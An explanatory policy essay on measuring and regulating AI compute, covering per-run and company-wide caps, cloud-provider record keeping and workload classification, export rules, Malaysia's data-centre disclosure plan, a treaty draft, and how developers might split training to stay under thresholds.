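Some politicians want to slow AI development as well as monitor it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) mentions William Lawrence, a newly elected member of the House who called for a pause. A law that slowed development by limiting compute would have to cover all of a company's compute, because a limit on each run would not restrict the rest of the company's research.

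Suppose a company has 100,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation they perform about 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. The company uses 60% of that to answer customers' queries, 30% for research and experiments, and 10%, or 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP, for one final training run. If the law capped each run at 10^26 FLOP, the company would shorten the final run by a fifth and use the spare compute for research. It could also train a second model just under the cap.

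A cap on the company's total compute would prevent it from adding chips, but the company could still change how it used the ones it had. If it moved half of the compute it uses to serve customers into research, its research compute would double while its total stayed the same. More research compute can speed up the search for better algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency doubled every nine months, the rate mentioned earlier, better algorithms alone would give a company with a fixed budget the equivalent of two and a half times as much compute each year.

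This is the reason to limit research and training together and leave service to customers outside the limit. Such a rule would also avoid restricting a company whose compute grows only because it has more users. But it would give developers a strong incentive to classify work as service. As with synthetic data, the operations are the same whoever the text is for, and a model that answers questions from the company's own researchers arguably belongs in both categories. A limit on total compute is much easier to administer, although it restrains research less reliably. The state laws couldn't currently support either limit, because they don't require companies to report their total compute or how they divide it.

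### Objections to the company as the unit

A revenue test can miss a rich newcomer. If investors gave a new company $3 billion and it trained a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP before selling anything, it would be a frontier developer in all three states and would have to report incidents and publish basic facts about its model. It would not need a risk framework or, in Illinois, an audit. New York's clause on civil penalties of up to $3 million names only large frontier developers. An investor's revenue would count only if the investor controlled the company or shared a controlling owner with it, so a technology giant's small minority stake would normally make no difference.

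The test also applies with a delay, so a company whose revenue first passes $500 million during 2027 doesn't become a large frontier developer until January 2028.

Spending is a better measure here because a newcomer has to spend heavily to train a frontier model, even if it earns nothing. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger would cover the company in the example as soon as it planned to spend more than $1 billion in the current year. California could make a similar change through its yearly review, which is meant to keep the definition of a large frontier developer focused on "well-resourced" companies.

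A spending threshold doesn't cover small companies that build dangerous models cheaply. According to SB 53, such models may one day pose catastrophic risks, and more legislation may then be needed. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the leading companies will still need separate oversight, because some risks will appear at those companies first or in a more severe form. They admit to having no very good answer for everyone else.

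Another objection is that a company's total doesn't tell someone choosing a model to build a product on anything about that model. A total of 2 × 10^26 FLOP could come from a single model or from forty small ones. This is a serious problem if companies report only the total, but much less so if the total only determines which companies the law covers, because the law can then require information about each model. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, for instance, that every publicly available model should have an up-to-date document describing how it is supposed to behave, with the developer free to decide what counts as a separate model. The state laws are less flexible, since the developer must file a report for each new frontier model and judge for itself when a modified version has changed enough to need another.

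A company test might also cover large firms that do little frontier work. The state laws largely avoid this by requiring both high revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a bank that only uses someone else's model has no duties as a developer. The compute test will exclude fewer companies as training gets cheaper. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, up from a handful today. A retailer with billions in sales that trained one such model would then have the same duties as a leading AI company.

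Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger has no compute test, so it depends on what counts as AI research. Their sample definition covers work meant to produce broadly capable models that match or surpass typical human reasoning. A carmaker's spending on self-driving software would probably not count, but if the carmaker also trained a general assistant with the same chips and engineers, someone would have to divide the costs. Regulators have the advantage of more experience with company accounts than with counting operations, but they would still face familiar accounting disputes over which salaries and experiments belong in the total.

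## What can a cloud provider see and report?

The developer supplies the compute figure whether a law counts by run or by company. But when a developer rents its chips, the compute provider also has records, because it needs to know how many chips it supplied, and for how long, to bill the developer. In 2024, Heim and colleagues proposed that governments use providers as intermediaries between themselves and AI developers, much as they already use banks to detect money laundering.

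A provider would have four roles under this proposal. As a securer, it would protect the models and data on its machines from theft. As a record keeper, it would store information about who used which chips. As a verifier, it would check that customers are who they claim to be and that their computing matches what they declared. As an enforcer, it would in some cases restrict or cut off customers who break the rules. For example, it could refuse to supply chips for a very large run until the developer proved that it had notified the government.

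Providers already do much of this for business reasons. According to Heim and colleagues, their ordinary security is good enough against opportunistic thieves but almost certainly inadequate against state-backed hackers. Providers can close a customer's account today but can't block a particular model, because they don't see which model a customer is running.

In many cases, the provider would keep its records and report them only if it found a violation or received a lawful request. For the largest training runs, a government might require a report every time.

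### What is in the records

Heim and colleagues worked out what providers know from published privacy policies and interviews with six companies.

| Information | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Often |
| Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Only by changing how the work runs, usually at a cost in speed |
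| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | Only by changing how the work runs, usually at a cost in speed |
| Code, training data, model | No | Does not apply |

The provider also knows how it has connected the machines. This matters because chips that can't exchange data quickly are unlikely to be training the same model.

Some customers rent "bare metal", meaning whole machines on which they control all the software. The provider then has fewer ways to observe what each chip is doing, although it still controls the network. Whether or not the customer rents bare metal, the provider doesn't normally know the purpose of the work, but it can ask the customer and compare the answer with the technical records.

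### Estimating how much compute a customer used

Heim and colleagues define compute accounting as estimating how many operations a customer's work took. The simplest method uses only the bill. Suppose a customer rents 32,500 H100s for 90 days. At their full 16-bit rate, these chips could perform 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in that time, so no model trained on them with 16-bit numbers can have taken more. To turn this limit into an estimate, the provider must assume a utilisation. At 40% the total is 10^26 FLOP, and at 20% it is half that.

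*Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) found that utilisation averaged about 20% for training on a group of NVIDIA's own clusters over two weeks. A developer would probably tune a run more carefully if it cost over $100 million, but the provider can't confirm this from the bill.

A provider can narrow the range by reading counters built into the chips. Pedersen and colleagues estimate utilisation this way:

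utilisation ≈ (active cycles ÷ total cycles) × (clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed)

Active cycles are those in which the chip's matrix-multiplication units are working. If half of all cycles are active while the chip runs at 80% of its maximum speed, utilisation is about 40%. In controlled tests with calculations of known size, this estimate was within two percentage points of the true value after a correction for padding. Across 608 real training jobs, its correlation with the utilisation reported by the training software was 0.78.

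Some of that disagreement came from the training software. For one job on 288 chips, the software reported 54% utilisation while the counters indicated 26%, because it miscounted the operations in an unusual model design. A developer who calculated training compute from the reported figure would have unintentionally overstated it by a factor of two. The European Commission expects such estimates to be accurate to within 30%.

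Counters also include the repeated calculations that the Commission lets developers leave out, which can make the count a third too high. They measure how busy the chip is regardless of the bit length of the numbers, so the provider has to find out separately whether the customer used 16-bit numbers or the faster 8-bit ones.

For many purposes a rough upper limit is enough. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a scheme in which the provider adds up a customer's chip-hours and raises a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold. For a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a warning at the halfway point would come after about 35 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation.

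### Telling training from other work

Workload classification means trying to work out what kind of computing a customer is doing, especially whether it is training or inference (the use of a finished model). The crudest method is to look at the customer's order. In 2024, a customer who ordered tens of thousands of accelerators on a fast network was more likely than others to be planning a large training run. Such an order is weaker evidence of training if the customer also serves millions of users.

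Power use and network traffic give better evidence of training. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training as a steady load that keeps thousands of chips near their rated power for days or months, while the inference load varies randomly. Heim and colleagues say that training also produces regular patterns of traffic between machines and little traffic to or from the internet.

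Earlier researchers had trained classifiers on data like this and reached 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubted that accuracy would carry over to commercial data centres, because the researchers had mostly run the workloads themselves on a few kinds of hardware. They also thought an error rate of 5% might be too high if each mistake could lead to a report to the government.

In April 2026, Ansari wrote that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against customers who disguise their work. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) published such a test in June, in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They recorded nine standard readings, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work as training.

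The researchers also disguised training in twenty ways, for instance by slowing the chips down, mixing training with inference or imitating cryptocurrency mining. Each time, they tested the classifier on a kind of disguise that was not in its training data. Average accuracy was 92.2%, but against the hardest disguises it ranged from 43% to 87%.

The most successful disguise alternated ordinary inference with short bursts of low-rank adaptation, a kind of fine-tuning that changes only a small fraction of a model's parameters. This is less of a concern for thresholds around 10^26 FLOP, because a developer can't easily do the main phase of training that way. A more serious limitation is that none of the tests used more than eight chips at once.

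A false alarm rate matters more when a provider checks more jobs. Among a million small jobs that involve no training, a rate of 3.06% would produce about 30,600 false alarms. Among a hundred very large ones, it would produce about three, and staff could ask those customers for an explanation. A provider should therefore select customers by size before classifying their jobs.

The chip readings also pass through software, so whoever controls that software can forge them. A provider can generally trust its own readings of a tenant's activity, but a regulator can be less sure of a provider's readings of the provider's own activity. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, instead used a sensor clamped around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. From five seconds of data, they distinguished training, inference and non-AI work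 with 97% accuracy.

Gargiulo and Kulp tested four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by between 28% and 69%. Their classifier detected three of them at least 99% of the time, even when it hadn't been trained on that disguise. It detected the fourth, a mixture of inference and low-rank adaptation, only 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. An additional rule raised this to at least 98%, but they wrote the rule with this disguise in mind, so it may do worse against a new one.

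*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, October 2026) tested whether a meter on a whole building's power supply would be enough to detect AI training. The chips in a large run calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false alarm rate.

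The best disguise varied the amount of work in each step. It hid up to 73% of the five-minute periods, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of the runs. In small-scale tests, a developer using this disguise needed 93% to 267% more compute to train a model equally well. The results are encouraging, but all the power data came from a simulation. The method would also flag other machinery with a similar rhythm.

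Even a perfect classifier wouldn't give the total the European Commission asks for. Generating private synthetic data is technically inference, so a provider that counted only work classified as training would miss operations the developer has to report.

### The proposed US rule on foreign customers

The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (January 2024) proposed requiring US cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report those who trained large AI models.

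Arnold & Porter (2024) traces the identity checks to a January 2021 executive order by President Trump aimed at foreign hackers who rent American servers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the duty to report AI training and extended the identity checks to foreign resellers.

Each provider would have needed a written programme for collecting, verifying and keeping information about its foreign customers. It would also have had to report training when it had "knowledge" that a transaction with a foreign customer resulted, or could result, in the training of a large model, according to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*. Mondaq, a publisher of legal alerts, adds that the Commerce Department could have ordered providers to bar or restrict customers to prevent malicious cyber activity.

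If providers must report only what they know, they have a reason not to classify their customers' work, because they can then truthfully say they don't know what is being trained. The Commerce Department seems to have anticipated this. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services*, the department asked which red flags should create a presumption that a foreign customer was training a large model, and left the technical definition of such a model to later rules. A good red flag would be something already in the billing records, such as 30,000 connected accelerators rented for three months.

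The proposal did not become a final rule while Executive Order 14110 was in force. Comments closed on 29 April 2024, and in April 2026 Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* still listed its status as "processing consultation". AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025, also lists it as not enacted. The revocation of Executive Order 14110 in January 2025 removed the basis for the AI reports but left in place the original basis for the identity checks, an earlier order by President Trump. The US addressed remote access to chips again in a rule of November 2026.

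### The cluster test

Executive Order 14110 also required anyone who owned or was building a large computing cluster to report its location and computing power, whoever its customers were. The requirement covered clusters with a capacity above 10^20 operations per second and internal networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. The networking condition excluded collections of chips too loosely connected to train a single large model.

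At 40% utilisation, a cluster right at the threshold performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second and reaches 10^26 FLOP, the order's threshold for a model, in about 29 days. If the owner reported the cluster a month after switching it on, the first such model could already be finished. A register of clusters would therefore be most useful if it included those still under construction, as the order required.

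This test lapsed with the rest of the order. Ansari argues that the order showed reporting by cloud providers to be feasible. The evidence for that is thin, because the rule on foreign customers was still a proposal when the order ended. One clear advantage of the cluster test over that rule was that it covered companies that own their chips and use them only for themselves.

### Developers that are their own providers

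Heim and colleagues would treat a developer with its own data centre as a provider too, so that it couldn't escape the rules by calling its computing internal. The developer would then be reporting on itself, with no outside provider to check its figures.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a developer that claims to use 80% of its data centre for inference and 20% for training, but is using the whole facility for one training run. With 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, the run would use 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP over 90 days. The developer would report 6.2 × 10^25, which is below 10^26. Both figures are consistent with the number of chips in the building, so an official would need evidence about what the chips were doing.

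Large cloud companies that train their own models, such as Google, have the same conflict of interest, though they may report well on other customers. A close partnership between a provider and a developer can create a similar conflict. In 2024, Heim and colleagues pointed to Microsoft's ties with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic, where both sides gain if the developer advances quickly. This is a significant weakness because cloud records should be most informative about these two developers.

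Heim and colleagues suggest direct inspections, protection for whistleblowers and rules to keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers. They compare the problem to corporations running their own banks. Inspections are probably the most useful of these for a developer that owns its chips, because there is no separate provider to keep independent.

### Resellers and colocation

A reseller rents capacity from a provider and rents it out again. Suppose a reseller takes 40,000 H100s for 90 days and divides them equally among eight customers. At 40% utilisation, the provider's records would show one customer using about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, although none of the eight could have used much more than 1.5 × 10^25. The provider would flag the reseller and wouldn't know the names of the customers using the chips.

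The 2024 proposal would have made US providers responsible for ensuring that their foreign resellers also checked customers' identities. This would help as long as the reseller was honest. A provider could stop supplying a dishonest reseller, but only after discovering the problem.

In colocation, the tenant owns the chips and the landlord supplies space, power and cooling. The landlord bills for these services and has no access to readings from the tenant's chips, but it can roughly estimate the number of chips from the tenant's power use. xAI's Colossus needs about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, so a tenant drawing 49 megawatts might have about 32,500 similar chips. The estimate would be wrong if the tenant's chips needed much more or less power.

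A landlord could also install the kind of power meter that Kimpson and colleagues propose, because their method needs no access to the machines. But it would be unwise to base a legal duty on the method until someone has tested it in a real data centre. It makes more sense to put the duty on the tenant, who knows what the chips are, and use the landlord's power records as a check. Some tenants are themselves compute providers and would have their own customer records.

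### Privacy and confidentiality

Customers pay providers to keep their work secret, and many wouldn't accept a provider that read their code or data for the government. Heim and colleagues also consider this unacceptable. Their proposal relies on records about the work, such as chip-hours and network traffic, and they want providers to explain in their terms of service how they will use these records.

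Keeping such records free of secrets is harder than it looks. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers used physical signals from chips to recover a model's design and parameters and to reconstruct users' text. Those attacks required much more detailed data than a monthly total of chip-hours. A government that only wants to know the size of a run should therefore ask for the total and leave the detailed measurements with the provider, which could delete them after a fixed period.

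Another objection is that the checks would affect too many people. The 2024 proposal covered every foreign customer, however small. Critics of such a broad requirement thought it would do little against hackers while harming privacy and the competitiveness of American providers. Heim and colleagues would check only customers who rent enough computing power to train a frontier model. These customers are few, and nearly all are companies, which have less protection under data-privacy law than individuals do. The checks would include domestic customers, because an American developer could also produce a dangerous model.

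Foreign customers may also fear that the US government will use the reports for espionage. Heim and colleagues take this concern seriously, noting that in 2022 the government used its surveillance powers to order Microsoft to give it access to more than 42,000 accounts. As one answer, they suggest that a US provider could report a customer in an allied country to that country's government, which would then share some information with the US government. This could work between close allies but is unlikely to reassure customers in China.

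They also hope that confidential computing will help. It uses protected hardware to let a customer prove a particular fact about its work without revealing anything else. A developer might prove, for instance, that it ran a required safety test. In 2024 nobody had fully validated such proofs in commercial use, and methods for proving how much compute a training run had used were among the less developed.

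## What does a national total of AI compute measure?

If every provider and data centre in a country reported to the government, officials could add up the figures to get a national total. They would first have to decide which compute counts as the country's. It could be the chips on its territory, the chips its companies own, the compute its companies use, or the compute used to train the models sold in its market.

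### Four totals for one country

Suppose a country has 200,000 H100s on its territory. American cloud companies own 150,000 of them. Local companies own the other 50,000, and 10,000 more abroad. The local companies rent a third of their chips to foreigners and use the remaining 40,000 themselves. They have never trained a large model, but businesses in the country can buy access to ten foreign models, each trained with 10^26 FLOP.

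| Meaning of "the country's compute" | Total | Who has the records |
|---|---|---|
| Chips on its territory | 200,000 H100s | Data centres and customs |
| Chips its companies own | 60,000 H100s | The owners |
| Computing power its companies use | 40,000 H100s | The users and their cloud providers |
| Training behind models sold in its market | 10^27 FLOP | Foreign developers |

The first three totals measure capacity and the last measures use, so they aren't directly comparable. The EU's AI Act applies to models sold in the EU but doesn't total their compute. Export controls have mostly applied to chips located in a given territory, because officials can stop a shipment.

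### What the real figures look like

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs and production data that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 is located in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share has been rising, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that draws on Epoch AI's research. It was 60% to 63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. China received about 18% of the world's AI chips, but they provided less than 10% of the computing power, so counting only chips would make China's share look nearly twice as large.

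Pilz and colleagues counted AI supercomputers instead. They estimated that the United States had about 75% of the total performance in March 2025 and China had 15%. China's share in their data had reached about 40% in early 2022, but they don't know whether that was a real trend or a result of incomplete data. The Federal Reserve (2026) treated such Chinese totals as lower bounds and left China out of its chart of planned clusters because it had too little information.

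The best ownership figures cover companies. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The American share by location must have been below 72% at that date, since it was lower in every year before 2025. Other American companies, such as CoreWeave and SpaceX, also own large numbers of chips, so the American share by ownership is probably several percentage points above the share by location. The size of the gap is uncertain because the two estimates use different methods, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* doesn't track where the chips are. The gap will be much larger for a country that mainly hosts foreign companies' data centres.

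Epoch AI's ownership figures also exclude chips smuggled into China. It separately estimates these at 660,000 H100 equivalents through 2025 (with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million), or roughly a third of China's total compute. Official trade records don't resolve the uncertainty because they conflict. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China.

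China's total is larger if it includes chips its companies rent abroad, which a Chinese customs register would not record. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, counts both these and the chips inside China, and estimates a total of about 2.8 million H100 equivalents in April 2026. ChinaTalk is confident in this figure only to within an order of magnitude. In November, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimated that foreign rentals made up about a fifth of China's supply and about a third of the compute it could use to train the most advanced models.

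Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million. Together, these two American companies may have used as much computing power as ChinaTalk attributes to all of China a few months later.

Training compute is usually assigned to countries by the developer's nationality, not by where the models are sold. Poleg adds up the estimated training compute of the models in an Epoch AI database and divides the compute of a multinational model equally among its countries. The United States and China account for nearly all of the total. Totals by market would look very different, because the leading American developers sell the same models in many countries. Two countries with the same models on sale would then have the same total, even if one had a million accelerators and the other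 had none.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The United States came close to rationing chips by country in January 2025, when the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule a week before President Biden left office. In the White House fact sheet *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the administration said it did not want to "offshore this critical technology" and wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails".

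The rule divided the world into three groups, according to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025). Companies from 19 low-risk destinations, including Australia, Ireland and Japan, had easy access to advanced chips. China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo had almost none. Dozens of countries in between, such as India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, each had a national cap.

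The cap was 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s. It applied to the cumulative installed base, so chips delivered in one year still counted in the next. Officials would normally approve licence applications until a country reached the cap, so importers in the same country were competing for one quota. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) planned a dashboard of country allocations.

One of the two large exceptions was the yearly allowance of 26.9 million TPP per customer, which did not count toward the national cap. Thirty customers who each used the full allowance would have imported more chips in one year than the cap permitted in total.

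The other exception was for validated operators, companies that BIS had approved after checking their security and their ties to embargoed countries. A company from a middle-tier country could apply for approval in one country at a time. The chips it installed there did not count towards the national cap, but they were limited to 633 million TPP (about 40,000 H100s) in early 2025, rising to just over 5 billion TPP (about 320,000 H100s) by 2027. Companies from the low-risk destinations could apply for a single approval that covered data centres in most of the world, within separate quotas.

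The "national" cap therefore limited only chips outside these exceptions. A middle-tier country with three validated operators at their 2027 limits could have had about a million H100s, with only 50,000 of them under the cap. The location of a company's headquarters could matter more than that of its chips.

The government never enforced the rule. It took effect on 13 January 2025, according to the Federal Register (2025), but companies had at least 120 days to comply, and the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. The Business Times' *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports* reports that in March 2026 the Commerce Department called the old framework "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous" and preferred deals like those in which Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates agreed to invest in the United States.

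The formal repeal came with a new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also abolished the yearly allowance and the scheme for validated data centres. The government replaced them with licence requirements for particular destinations and for data centres that provide a certain amount of computing power to Chinese companies.

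### Malaysia's disclosure plan

A host country has more direct access to data centres than a foreign exporter. On 12 November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced that the law would require data centres to disclose their electricity use and how many GPUs (the most common kind of accelerator) they import. He said the government also needed to know each site's location, operator and the large cloud companies behind it, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). Malaysia had approved 117 data centre projects, and 55 of them had begun operating.

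The resulting total would cover only part of Malaysia's compute. *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that data centres will have to declare only GPUs under US export controls. That limit makes sense if the aim is to show Washington that restricted chips are staying in Malaysia, but the total would leave out older or less powerful chips. The Digital Ministry expects to put its data centre bill before Parliament in 2027, if the government approves it.

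The trade ministry also does not yet have details of operators' customers in China. Operators did not previously have to disclose these details, and most have confidentiality agreements with their clients. Colocation companies may not know who ultimately uses the chips in their buildings. An analyst at MBSB Research suggested a secure, confidential way of reporting that would let the authorities identify the relevant sites without exposing commercial secrets.

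A count of imports can also be too high. Johari said some tenants had rented space in local data centres, imported GPUs and later sent them abroad. Officials would have to subtract those exports to know how many remained. They would also need the model of each chip to calculate its computing power, but Johari did not say whether operators would have to provide models or serial numbers. Electricity figures could reveal discrepancies, but they can't replace a chip count.

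### Why treaty drafts rely on states

The main argument for reporting by country under a treaty is that states can be held responsible. They are the parties to the treaty, and they can compel companies to report. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, for example, a government can require owners by law to declare their chips. It can also examine sales records, interview data centre technicians and send the police if it suspects that someone is hiding chips. If an undeclared cluster turns up, the other parties can hold the state responsible without first working out which company owned it.

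This draft, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. The draft defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Under the draft, each state would promise not to exceed certain limits or let anyone in its jurisdiction do so.

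| What the draft covers | Size | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | Above 10^22 FLOP | Report in advance and obtain approval |
| Training run | Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Chip cluster | Above 16 H100 equivalents | Keep in a declared, monitored facility |

Within 120 days, each state would submit a register of these clusters to a central technical body and update it at least every 90 days. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, how they are connected, and their serial numbers where available. States would also announce any transfer of AI chips 14 days ahead and wait for approval. For a run above 10^22 FLOP, the state would supply the training code and data along with an estimate of the compute, and American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve the run in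 writing.

The limit on clusters helps enforce the limit on runs. At 50% utilisation with 8-bit numbers, 16 H100s take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with an undeclared cluster just under the limit could therefore do a small run unnoticed, but a prohibited one would be impractical. The thresholds are very low by current standards. DeepSeek-V3, at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, would be illegal to train, although it is well below the EU's threshold of 10^25.

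Arms control offers precedents for such declarations. The parties to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 exchanged lists of their large warships and the tonnage of each. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the locations of their strategic weapons under the START I treaty of 1991. After joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States passed a law in 1998 to make its companies comply.

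The articles on training and chips in the MIRI draft don't limit the total number of chips a country may have. Each state reports figures for individual clusters and training runs. These are more useful than a single national total because other countries can check a declared cluster against what they see at its location.

Scher and colleagues concede that a country's declarations may not provide enough assurance if it deliberately undermines its own register, so they would add intelligence gathering and inspections at the request of other parties. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that whoever has custody of the chips should report computation to both a national and an international agency. Later, the hardware itself would also report to the international agency. A government could then no longer falsify the total just by changing the figures it passed on.

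Some important places also fit poorly into a system of states. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main treaty on nuclear weapons. It accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar one for chips. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says members would have to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to enforce the ban on countries outside the agreement, but would not have to enforce it themselves.

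No government has adopted the draft, and its drafters acknowledge that the political will does not exist. An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also made states responsible. They would agree not to develop systems above a "moratorium threshold" and would regulate development above a separate "danger threshold".

### One large run or thousands of small jobs

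As with a single machine like Colossus, an accurate count of a country's chips gives little information about how people use them. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI used about half of its compute for inference in 2025 and the rest for research and training, which had the larger share in 2024. An official who knew only the number of chips would not notice such a shift.

Much of the AI compute in a national total belongs to companies that don't train advanced models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reaches the same conclusion about the world as a whole. A national total can therefore grow quickly because companies add compute for ordinary services, while the largest training runs stay the same size.

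ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* tries to break down a national total by use. It estimates that China needs the equivalent of 237,000 H100s working continuously for inference. Under its assumptions, deployed inference chips are busy only about 55% of the time, so the country needs about 431,000 of them. Training requires another 128,000, for a total of roughly 558,000. ChinaTalk then assumes that only 20% of all China's chips are in operation at any moment, which puts the national total at 2.8 million.

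This matches ChinaTalk's count of chips almost exactly, but the agreement is weak evidence. ChinaTalk considers 10% to 30% plausible for the share of chips in operation, and that range alone would put the total between 1.9 million and 5.6 million. The split between training and inference also comes from assumptions about demand, because nobody observed how the chips were used.

If the estimate is right, less than 5% of China's chips are for training. At 40% utilisation, those 128,000 chips could still complete sixteen runs of 10^26 FLOP in a year, or a single run sixteen times as large. All 2.8 million could reach 10^26 FLOP in about 25 hours. For a country this size, an official can't tell from the national total whether a run above the threshold has taken place.

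A national total is more informative for a small country. With 2,000 H100s at the same utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take four years. A country needs about 8,000 to finish one within a year, so an official could reasonably rule out such a run in a country with far fewer, provided the total was complete and local developers weren't renting chips abroad. The total is much less useful for checking the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, which 80 H100s could reach in a year.

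A breakdown by cluster would help in larger countries. Suppose two countries each have 50,000 H100s, one in a single cluster and the other in fifty clusters of 1,000. The large cluster could reach 10^26 FLOP in about two months, while each small cluster would need eight years. An official with a register like the one in the MIRI draft could therefore concentrate on the first country, unless the second had found a way to train one model across many sites.

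## How does each unit fare when training is divided up?

In the opening example, a developer spread one model's training over three groups of chips, and no group's total reached the threshold. Some bank customers similarly break a large transaction into smaller ones so that their bank won't report it, which is known as structuring. Heim and colleagues warned in 2024 that AI developers might do something like this, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) calls it "compute structuring". Developers also divide training for ordinary reasons, such as a shortage of chips or electricity in one place.

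Heim and Koessler argue that compute thresholds are hard to circumvent because training with less compute generally produces a less capable, and therefore less risky, model. But splitting the same training across several places lowers the reported figures while producing much the same model.

The table shows when each unit's total still includes all the training behind one model.

| Training divided between | Training run | Developer | Compute provider | Country |
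|---|---|---|---|---|
| Providers or accounts | Always | Always | Only if someone matches customers' identities | If all the chips are there |
| Successive stages | If the count is cumulative | If one company does every stage within the period counted | If the customer stays and the records go back far enough | If all the chips are there |
| Distant sites | Always | Always | If it supplies every site | If all the sites are there |
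| Affiliated companies | If the company that reports knows the others' share | If the law adds affiliates together | If it knows who owns its customers | If all the chips are there |

Even a complete national total would mix the run with all the country's other computing.

### Between providers or accounts

If a customer has several accounts with one provider, the provider can add up the compute they use once it knows who is behind each. For the few customers who rent enough chips to train a frontier model, Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing from the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to riskier customers. The bank looks for whoever ultimately owns or controls the customer (the "beneficial owner") and may commission an intelligence report.

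A developer can also move from one provider to the next. If it rents 32,500 H100s from each of three providers in turn, for 30 days each at 40% utilisation, each provider's total is about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of a 10^26 threshold. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record the rate of computing as well as the total. At this rate, the chips would reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, so each provider would have a reason to ask questions after 30 days. Any group of chips reaches the threshold eventually, so a rule based on the rate has to specify a period.

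Recording the rate doesn't help if the developer uses several providers at once. If it uses 8,125 H100s from each of four providers, each provider records only a quarter of the run's rate and total. Somebody has to combine the four sets of records, and Kryś and colleagues think detection will be difficult unless providers share information. Similarly, Ansari notes that identity checks are straightforward for one provider but don't stop a customer from dividing its work among several.

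A government could collect the records and add them up by beneficial owner, but providers would then have to report customers well below the threshold. To catch a run split equally among four providers, they would have to report anyone who used a quarter of the threshold, or a tenth if the run were split among ten. Ansari cites a RAND analysis in which the training of BLOOM, an open language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, could in theory pass as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP. An H100 at 40% utilisation takes about 7,000 hours to perform 10^22 FLOP, which costs about $12,600 at $1.80 an hour. Requiring reports on every order of that size would cover a great many ordinary customers.

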